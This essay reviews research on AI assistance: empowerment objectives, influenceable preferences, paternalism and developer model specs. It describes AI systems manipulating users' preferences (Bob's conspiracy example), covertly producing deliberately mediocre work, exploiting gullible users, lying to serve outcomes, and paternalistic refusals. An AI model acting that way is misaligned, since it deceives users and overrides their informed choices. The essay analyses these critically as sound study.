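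Still, a complete list of causes wouldn't show which of them are her aims. Loneliness might give her a good reason to watch videos, or it might be a weakness that the app exploits. The theorems therefore support the view that a capable helper needs a predictive model of people, and perhaps a causal one if their circumstances change. They don't show that it needs to distinguish people's aims from the impulses that also influence their behaviour.

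### Widening what a person can do

A helper based on empowerment tries to increase what a person can bring about, without working out which outcome she wants. Researchers define empowerment as the mutual information between her actions and later states:

*I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*).

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is what she does, *S*′ is a later state and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. Empowerment is how much we would learn about the later state by finding out what she does now.

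Suppose Nadia is in a hallway with four doors to four different rooms, and she is equally likely to choose each. Before she chooses, our uncertainty about where she will be is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Once we know which door she chose, we have no uncertainty left, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If someone locks two of the doors, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If all four doors are open but each leads to a random room, it is zero, because her choice doesn't affect where she ends up. For similar reasons, Du and colleagues point out that a robot which controls doors shouldn't simply open all of them. One may be too small for the person to get through, and two others may lead to the same place.

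Empowerment is usually defined as the most influence a person could have. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead uses "effective empowerment", which depends on how the person actually behaves. If Nadia chooses her bedroom 70% of the time and each of the other three rooms 10% of the time, her empowerment is still 2 bits by the usual definition, but her effective empowerment is about 1.36 bits.

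Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a simulated grid. An assistant could move the heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person, but it didn't know where she wanted to go. The table shows how often she reached her goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
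| Infers which of two goals she has, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers which of two goals she has, neither correct | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference worked best when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the place the person was trying to reach. She then stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing more about her goal. The empowerment assistant avoided this mistake, but its help was less direct, so she took more steps to reach her goal.

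The researchers also had 20 people play Lunar Lander with an artificial copilot. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for empowerment, compared with 17% when it didn't. The researchers roughly estimated empowerment from how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied in ten random simulations. The bonus led the copilot to steady the craft, which made steering easier. But training also rewarded both copilots for landing in the right place, although they couldn't see where that was. The study therefore shows that empowerment can be a useful addition to a goal, not that it can replace one. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering, so the player couldn't land.

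In harder versions of the grid, with more blocks, this early method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced a method that learns to estimate effective empowerment from experience, and tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The "human" cook was a program that imitated human players. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

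| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the cook's reward function | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Uses the method from 2020 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new assistant learned to follow the cook's lead without inferring what the cook wanted. In one case it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This is impressive, but the assistant that did infer a reward function was a weak competitor. It did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The results show that the new method improves on the old one, but they give little idea of how it would compare with good inference or work with real people.

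### Finishing predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which suggest code as a person types. These assistants often start well and then guess wrongly what the programmer intends, so she has to find and fix the mistake. The researchers trained theirs to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

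To find those points, they used a language model to estimate how predictable each piece of an existing program was. Suppose the next three tokens (words or parts of words) each have a 95% chance of being what the programmer would write, but the fourth has only a 50% chance. The chance of getting the first three right is about 86%, which falls to about 43% for all four. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant would learn to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to her. Writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so letting the assistant write it saves her effort for the choices that matter.

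In simulations where a language model played the programmer, its success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained more conventionally on the same programs. The researchers then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The second assistant was the same small language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

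| | Trained for empowerment | Without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People preferred the assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions. Some of its advantage may come from brevity alone, because the study didn't include an equally brief assistant that stopped at arbitrary points. The simulations did include assistants trained to stop at fixed or random lengths, and the empowerment assistant outperformed them. The study of real programmers mainly measured what they liked and accepted rather than whether they wrote better programs.

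Even so, this is a good example of help that relies on a predictive model alone. The assistant had to predict what the programmer would type, but it didn't need information about why she was writing the program. The model that selected the training examples had no access to the problem she was trying to solve.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that similar assistants could take over other predictable actions, but it is less clear that the method would work outside programming. The predictable parts of writing code are usually routine, whereas in other settings a person's most predictable action may be the one they least endorse. On Sunday the student will very probably paste in her essay question. At midnight Nadia will very probably watch another video, and an assistant that completed predictable actions would start it for her.

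### When more options are worse

The owner of the smart pantry bought small bags of Doritos to limit how many he ate. With one bag in the kitchen, he can eat none or one that evening, which gives him up to 1 bit of empowerment. With three bags, he can eat none, one, two or three, which gives him up to 2 bits. A pantry designed to maximise his empowerment would therefore tend to order more bags, which would undo his attempt to limit himself.

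One reply is that the pantry should look further ahead. Debt, illness and exhaustion limit what people can do later, so an assistant that considered the next ten years would have a reason to discourage someone from gambling away his savings. This works for the gravest harms but less well for Doritos, since a man who eats too many can still do nearly everything he could before. It would also lead an assistant to discourage some good choices. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that a family who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

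Effective empowerment handles the Doritos better. If the man always finishes three bags but sometimes resists one, his behaviour is more predictable with three, so his effective empowerment is lower. But his being less predictable with one bag is a poor reason to favour the smaller supply. Someone who went to bed on time every night would get no effective empowerment from that choice, while someone who tossed a coin each night to decide could get 1 bit, even though the person with the good habit is no worse off.

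The pantry could also give its owner a new option, such as a lock that he can set at noon and that stays shut until morning. He couldn't lock the pantry before, so offering the lock increases his empowerment. Once he sets it, though, he has fewer options for the evening, so the goal of empowering him would favour opening it. The designer would have to make an exception so that the pantry keeps to his noon choice even if he asks for food at midnight. This exception is a normative assumption, but the pantry doesn't have to infer his motives, because he has said in advance which choice he wants it to respect.

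More generally, someone has to decide which options count. If a designer records which chair Nadia sits in, a locked room with four chairs can give her 2 bits of empowerment, as much as the hallway with four doors. Most people would say that being able to leave the room matters more than being able to change chairs, but that judgement can't come from the formula. It depends on what people care about, so choosing which states to record still seems to depend on their motives.

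Defenders of empowerment can answer that a designer only needs to know what is useful for almost any aim, such as health, free time, money and the ability to move around, and not what Nadia in particular wants. That seems right, but the designer still needs a general understanding of human aims, and has little guidance when two useful things conflict.

Effective empowerment offers another answer, because it gives weight to the states a person's own behaviour tends to reach. A designer who relies on this has to assume that the person wants to reach those states, which may be false of Nadia at midnight. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as "a proxy for the human's reward function". Judging how good a proxy it is requires some knowledge of what the person wants.

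A developer also has to choose whether to measure the student's empowerment with the assistant or without it. With the assistant, she can produce an essay on any subject in a minute, so she has a great deal of control over what she hands in, but her ability to write without it may decline each year. An assistant that maximised her empowerment with its help could make her dependent on it. A developer who cared about her need for competence would measure her empowerment without the assistant, for example by testing what she can write unaided, and could do so without a model of her motives.

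### The standards of a good assistant

Empowerment still helps people get what they want, whatever that is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences shouldn't be the target of alignment at all.

They point out that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the person's reasons. Without those reasons, a system can't predict how the person would rank options it hasn't seen. The student would rather have an essay written for her than write it herself, but whether she would also want a letter to her grandmother written for her depends on why she prefers this for the essay.

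Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also that they aren't equally good. A system that gives every option a single score has to rank them anyway, and it might steer her towards the higher-scoring option before she has made up her mind.

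Preferences change, too. Some changes come from better information, and a system could allow for those by serving informed preferences. But people also adapt their preferences to oppressive conditions, or take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, and their later preferences needn't be better informed than their earlier ones. A system that serves only current preferences may have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Other people's values and expectations also shape what someone prefers, so a system needs a standard for which of these influences are acceptable.

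Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system needs some standard other than preferences to decide which preferences to serve, so developers should aim at that standard directly. A system with a particular task should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It would recognise that it may be wrong about what a user wants, and it would leave hard choices to her while helping her make them well. It would put her values before her immediate requests where necessary, and refuse to harm other people for her.

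They argue that developers already do much of this. In RLHF, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would like to receive it. Their ratings, which developers call preferences, are evidence of whether an answer meets a standard. This description fits paid raters with written instructions better than it fits the ordinary users whose thumbs-up ratings OpenAI added to ChatGPT's training in 2025.

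An AI system could follow the norms of a tutor or a doctor, and these might take the place of a model of the user's motives. When a pupil asks for a finished essay, a good tutor asks to see a draft or works through the question with her. He doesn't need to know whether she is panicking about the deadline or has never cared about the subject. Similarly, a good doctor checks for allergies before prescribing a drug and doesn't hand out opioids on request, whatever the patient's reason for asking.

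### Where the norms come from

Such rules work partly because the people who developed them understood human motives. Doctors are careful with opioids because they know patients can keep craving them after the pain has gone. Tutors ask for drafts because they know pupils take shortcuts. Many countries let customers cancel a door-to-door purchase within a few days because legislators knew people buy things under pressure. A system that followed these rules would benefit from other people's model of motives, though that model would describe typical people and not the particular person it was helping.

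This counts against the means claim if that claim requires the system itself to model people's motives. Even the weaker claim that somebody has to understand those motives is uncertain. If pupils whose tutors asked for drafts wrote better a year later, other tutors could adopt the practice without knowing why it worked. Developers could use hindsight feedback to find rules in the same way. They would still need a standard for what counts as better writing, but not a theory of why pupils take shortcuts.

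Norms can also rest on mistaken beliefs. Doctors once commonly kept cancer diagnoses from patients, partly because they believed the truth would take away all hope. A system that followed the norms of that time would have repeated this mistake with every patient, with no way to notice when one wanted to know.

Most roles also require some judgement about the individual. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, although they reject preferences as the target of alignment. They write that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help, and that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. But they insist that learning those preferences is a separate task from learning how to assist someone in light of them.

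They propose a fairly rich model in which people evaluate options by several distinct values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then decide. To account for mistakes, they suggest treating people as "resource rational", meaning that people make good use of limited time and attention. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer.

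Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach may avoid the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. If so, that is because resource rationality is a normative assumption, the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows is necessary. It is more plausible than assuming that people never make mistakes or make only random ones. But people can think for a long time and talk themselves into a decision they regret.

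A general-purpose assistant also has to work out which role it is in. If the student hands over her notes and asks for an essay, a secretary might reasonably type one up, but a tutor shouldn't. The assistant can do either job, and which one is appropriate depends on why she is asking. Her school could settle this by giving her a product that only tutors, or the assistant could ask her what she wants from the course. Otherwise it has to infer at least that much about her purpose to know which norms to follow.

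Norms for human roles also rely on institutions to enforce them. A doctor who prescribes recklessly, for example, can lose her licence. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems are still not constrained by the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to people. Doctors also see each patient only briefly, so their profession has never needed a rule about talking to the same patient late into the night, every night, which an AI system can do.

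A companion chatbot does need a model of its users' motives, and no existing role supplies one. Of the two men who talk to a chatbot every evening, one has just moved to a new city and the other is avoiding his friends. A good friend would keep both of them company for a while, but would soon start asking the second man why he never calls anyone. The chatbot's developer could look for a suitable rule by trying several and following users for a year to see how they fared. If the developer can't wait that long, the chatbot will have to do what the friend does and find out why each man talks to it.

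## What should a system do when a person's wishes and needs conflict?

A person's wishes and needs can conflict even when a system understands both correctly. The student may need to learn the subject but want only a finished essay. Or suppose Daniel, who has just lost his job, tells a chatbot that he wants comfort and no advice. His employer allows ten days for an appeal, and eight have passed. If the chatbot does as he asks, it may make his evening easier, but he may lose his best chance of getting the job back. If it starts drafting the appeal, it ignores a clear request from an adult about his own life.

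### Checking a choice or overriding it

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. John Stuart Mill made the classic case against it in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force to stop an adult from harming others, but not merely for her own good. He argued that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances much better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong. He also thought that people develop their abilities by making choices, so they lose that practice when others choose for them, even if the others choose well.

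Mill objected to compulsion, but not to warning people, arguing with them or pleading with them. An assistant that refuses to write a student's essay doesn't compel her to do anything, since she can write it herself or use another assistant. But a system can also interfere without compulsion, for example by deliberately writing a mediocre essay so that she learns to rely on herself. She would lose control over the decision without knowing it, which seems worse than an open refusal.

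Mill also discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only to check that a choice is informed and voluntary, or to stop one that isn't, while a hard paternalist also overrides informed, voluntary choices.

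A soft paternalist would want the assistant to find out whether the student knows that she will sit the June exam without the assistant, and whether she is panicking about the deadline. If she is calm, knows about the exam and wants only the certificate, refusing for her own good would be hard paternalism. Refusing because the essay would deceive her teacher would not be paternalism. The chatbot could mention the appeal deadline to Daniel. If he already knows about it and has decided not to appeal, steering every conversation back to the subject until he gives in would be hard paternalism.

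Feinberg thought a choice should have to be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. This is a stronger reason to interrupt Daniel, who cannot make up a missed deadline, than to interrupt a student over one week's homework. If Daniel said he was thinking of killing himself, the chatbot should urge him to get help at once, even though he had not asked for advice.

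Almost every choice is a little impulsive or uninformed, so soft paternalism can expand to permit nearly any intervention. If a system treats wanting only a certificate as proof that the student isn't thinking clearly, it will end up treating every choice it disagrees with as involuntary. It needs separate evidence, such as a false belief about the exam or a history of changing her mind by morning.

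Some people defend hard paternalism. Seat-belt laws apply even to drivers who understand the risk and would rather not wear a belt, and many people accept them because wearing a belt is a small burden and often saves lives. This argument could support a companion app that suggests a break after three hours and makes everyone wait a minute before continuing. It gives much less support to refusing the student's request for an essay, because the refusal is a greater burden on her and there is weaker evidence that it would improve her life.

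Mill exempted children from his principle, and developers also treat them differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'. If the student is fifteen, her parents and school also have some authority over how she learns, which they wouldn't have if she were forty and had paid for the course herself.

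### When the system changes what people want

Someone who talks to an assistant every day for a year may come to want different things because of it. The assistant might satisfy her wishes by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which of a person's preferences a system should serve if it can change them.

In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier.

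The paper represents a person's state of mind as θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, so she may score the same event differently at different times. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. To train the system, a developer must choose which θ's reward function to use for each event.

In another example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. The table shows the totals if the system can act three times.

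| Whose preferences count | Show Bob conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |

A system that served Bob's preferences at each moment would accept his early displeasure in order to make him easier to please. One that served his final preferences would have even more reason to change him, because it would ignore his original objections. Only a system that served his initial preferences would protect him from this change.

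But serving initial preferences can also prevent changes that people would welcome. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would win him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences at the start, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might encourage those patterns long after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

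Following a person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent unwelcome changes either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would hate it once he started.

These choices roughly match existing methods. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to serving people's preferences at each moment. Standard RLHF resembles serving final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. If a developer learned a person's preferences once and then trained a system on them, the system would serve that person's initial preferences.

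They also prove that the problem arises with numbers other than Bob's. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, and a system can move her permanently from one to the other. Her average reward after the change, by her new standards, would be higher than the best she could get by her old standards without it. Then a system that serves her preferences at each moment, and plans far enough ahead, will always change her.

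Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait gets an immediate response, so a system that considers only the next click will recommend it. A system that plans further ahead could learn that clickbait makes people trust and use its recommendations less.

The mathematics can't show which changes are welcome. Bob's numbers would also fit a student who dislikes her first history lessons and then comes to love the subject. Most people would praise the student's teacher, though they would blame a system for what happened to Bob.

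### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has problems. A developer could have the system serve the preferences a person would have had without it, but then it couldn't help her improve on them. The system could instead serve her preferences at each moment, provided it doesn't alter how they develop, but in most of the paper's examples its only option is then to do nothing. Or the developer could decide which of her preferences are correct. That requires a judgement about her life, and Derek's case shows that serving the chosen preferences can still lead someone away from them.

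The paper's own proposal is that a system should do only what every state of mind the person could reach would rate at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected reward under *R*_θ with the system ≥ expected reward under *R*_θ if it does nothing, for every θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system should choose one that it couldn't improve for any state of mind without making it worse for another. Suppose the student could be in one of two states of mind and would score three responses as follows.

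| | Write the essay | Give a lesson | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student tonight | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The student in June | −5 | 8 | 0 |

The essay fails the test because in June she would rather have had no help. The lesson passes, so the system would offer one, even though she asked for an essay and places very little value on a lesson tonight. If she is so tired that a lesson is worth −1 to her, the only option that passes is to do nothing.

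The rule guarantees that the system leaves no version of her worse off than if it had done nothing. This helps protect against manipulation and would save Bob from the conspiracy theories. But it also prevents the system from helping some versions of her if any other version would be worse off. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only policy the rule permits.

Carroll and colleagues' results assume that the developer already knows every preference a person could come to have and how the system would affect those preferences. So inferring preferences more accurately wouldn't by itself show which ones should count. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often do an acceptable job of helping friends whose preferences are changing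 without a theory of which preferences count.

### Setting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* builds on this model but argues that influence is natural and unavoidable, so developers should govern it instead of trying to prevent it. The paper divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A system would try to improve the person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within five limits.

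| Limit | What the system should avoid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Setting a person's wants, goals, identity and values against one another | Encouraging a man who works to support his family to work so much that he neglects them |
| Reflective endorsement | Leading her to a life she later rejects | Making Derek a poet |
| Bounded influence | Changing her preferences too far or too fast | A video feed that leaves her unable to enjoy anything long |
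| Epistemic integrity | Making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | Showing Bob conspiracy theories |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off options while it is unsure what she wants | Steering her into a career after one conversation |

The limits work better together than separately. Once Bob became a conspiracy theorist, he would endorse his new life, so reflective endorsement wouldn't protect him, but epistemic integrity would. Alice is a harder case. If her assistant made her care less about her health without telling her anything false, she would pass both tests, so the limit on influence would have to provide most of the protection.

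To measure influence, the paper compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have under a baseline. If Δ(*t*) is the difference at time *t*, the system must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every time *t*.

Here *B* is a total budget for influence and δ_max is a cap. Suppose the student's interest in history would stay at 3 out of 10 under the baseline, but an assistant raises it to 5 and it stays there. The weekly difference of 2 adds up to 20 after ten weeks and 104 after a year. A fixed budget would run out even though her interest rose only once, and a lasting love of history would use up more of it than a brief obsession. Developers could avoid this by counting only new changes. The cap also needs revision. In the paper, it is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline.

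The choice of baseline matters even more. The paper suggests that in education the baseline could be what a human tutor would have done. If a tutor would also have raised the student's interest to 5, the difference is zero and the assistant has used none of its budget. This baseline allows a welcome change that a baseline of doing nothing might rule out. But the developer now has to decide what a good tutor would do, and that decision largely determines which changes count as welcome.

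*Constructive Alignment* presents the five limits as one possible set and leaves the budget, the cap and the baseline open. It acknowledges that comparing a system with no intervention works badly if a person is already addicted or facing discrimination, because she may continue to be harmed if the system does nothing. It also proposes stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a chatbot that comforts Daniel once would need less supervision than one that talks to him every night for a year.

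### Consent, honesty and outcomes

Laukkonen and colleagues use consent to distinguish guidance from paternalism. They compare a good AI system to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want professional judgement but make the final decision themselves. A user could authorise a system to help her act on her longer-term goals, and it could then resist requests that conflict with them. If the student said in September that she wanted to learn to write, the assistant could ask her for a draft in November. Laukkonen and colleagues would judge the assistant's success partly by whether she could later do the work herself.

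This is a good answer as long as she consents. If she says in November that she has changed her mind, the assistant faces the same problem as in Alice's case. Her September request can't bind her forever, but it would be useless if the assistant dropped it as soon as she seemed tempted.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal. For example, people say they want accurate and honest answers but often reward flattery. The paper proposes training systems to be competent, meaning that they solve the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Developers would judge a business plan, for instance, by whether the business succeeds rather than whether the client liked the plan.

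Kazeev and Phan recognise that this could create what they call a "paternalism loophole", because a system judged purely by outcomes would learn to lie when lying helps the user. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade a patient to keep taking it, and overstating a runner's chances may get her through training for a marathon. They make honesty a constraint, so that no benefit to the user can justify deceiving her. A system could still choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, as an honest doctor does.

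Under this proposal, a chatbot could comfort Daniel tonight and raise the appeal gently, but it couldn't tell him he was certain to win. The proposal is less helpful with the student. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which outcome counts as success, and that choosing among contested goals is a legitimate matter of values. If she wants only a certificate, their standard of competence gives no clear reason to teach her instead. Despite their paper's title, Kazeev and Phan say more about how a system may pursue someone's goals than about when it should question them.

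### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest. Askell and Carlsmith write that if Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide this while showing that it cares about the person having other support. So it might comfort Daniel and ask whether he has told anyone else about his job.

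They also tell Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The failures they list include lecturing people who haven't asked for moral guidance and being condescending about their ability to make informed decisions. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so and not pass off weaker work, such as a deliberately mediocre essay, as its best.

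These instructions are closer to soft than to hard paternalism, but they leave a lot to Claude's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith prefer judgement to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, though they accept that relying on judgement makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Two students could make the same request and get different answers, and an outside auditor might struggle to say which answer was wrong.

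OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec gives more prominence to the user's intent. Newsroom America quotes the company as describing this as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The Spec also includes care as a value, which involves considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A new section explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone intends.

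The update adds a default of supporting human agency. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), allowed users or developers to override many defaults, though not the most basic rules. If the new default works the same way, the assistant might begin by offering the student help with an outline, and she could tell it to stop.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Easy cases need little guidance, since nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a chatbot should mention a deadline a user has forgotten. Developers disagree more about what it should do if the user says he knows about the deadline and asks it to drop the subject.

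### The dangers of knowing why

A system that models motives might detect such conflicts earlier, but it can also be confidently wrong about them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 students who ask for an essay would later regret getting one. If a system flags 90 of them and 180 of the other 900, two-thirds of the students it flags would have had no regrets. Asking those 180 students a question would delay them by a few seconds, while refusing to write the essay would deny them help they would not have regretted.

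Such errors can be hard to correct. If the student says she doesn't care about the subject, a system that has already inferred she is panicking can treat that as another symptom. Developers can reduce this risk by letting people see and change what the system has inferred, and by making it give real weight to their corrections. Those corrections won't always be right, but a system that could dismiss all of them would have no way to detect its mistakes.

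Modelling someone's motives also requires intimate data. Behaviour latticing, for example, inferred people's motives from several days of screen recordings. Such recordings can include medical searches, arguments with a partner and messages from friends who never agreed to take part. The limits in *Constructive Alignment* would require even more data, since a system would have to track how someone's beliefs and preferences changed over months. Keeping the data on the person's own device and deleting the recordings after use would help, but the remaining summary could be more sensitive than any single recording. A friend, an insurer or a blackmailer could all use a record that Daniel feels worthless when he is out of work.

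A company can use the same knowledge to exploit him. If it knows he feels most alone on Sunday evenings, it could encourage him to call his sister then, or offer him a more affectionate chatbot for twenty pounds a month. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies already optimise systems to influence purchases and engagement.

Avoiding models of people's motives wouldn't remove this danger. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to exploit the gullible ones without being given a theory of their motives. An explicit model makes exploitation easier to plan and to apply in new situations, but auditors can also inspect it if the company lets them. A company that wants to use such a model for its customers' benefit could promise not to use it for advertising or pricing, and let outsiders check.

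### Asking, warning and setting defaults

Because a system may misjudge what someone needs, it should usually start with a response that would cause little harm or inconvenience if it were wrong. Asking is often the simplest option. A student can answer "Do you want to learn this or just get it finished?" in a moment. But Askell and Carlsmith count asking too many questions during simple tasks as a failure.

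The wording of a question can also influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described the same results as survival rates rather than death rates. "Shall we start with your ideas?" will probably lead more students to write their own essays than "Shall I write it for you?" Neither wording is neutral, so a developer should test several wordings and check which answers people still agree with a week later.

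When the system already knows about a conflict, it can tell the person. The assistant could tell the student that it can write the essay tonight but that she will have to write one alone in June, and offer to help her practise. This warns her, as Mill thought the man at the bridge should be warned, and leaves the decision to her. A warning works best when she has overlooked something. If she hears the same one every Sunday, it becomes nagging, and she may switch to an assistant that doesn't give it.

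A reversible default requires even less of her. The assistant could begin with an outline and write the full essay if she asks again. This would help a student who hadn't thought about the choice, and one who had would need to send only one more message. But people often accept whatever a product does first, so a default can influence them a great deal without persuading them of anything. It is a mild response only if she knows about it and can change it easily, and hiding the setting four menus deep would make it closer to a refusal.

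Alice could also choose a default for herself in advance, like the pantry owner who sets a lock at noon. She could tell her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food until a day after she cancels the arrangement. If she wanted to cancel only because she was hungry, she would probably decide to keep the arrangement by the next morning, and if she had really changed her mind, she would have lost one meal. The delay gives her earlier request some force without binding her permanently. She should be able to choose its length, and it shouldn't apply in an emergency.

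These responses don't all work equally well when time is short. Daniel can't appeal after the deadline, so the chatbot shouldn't wait a week to see how he feels. It could tell him that he has two days left, offer to draft a short letter that he can send or delete in the morning, and then go back to comforting him. If he says he knows about the deadline and doesn't want the job back, the chatbot should accept this unless there is a specific reason not to.
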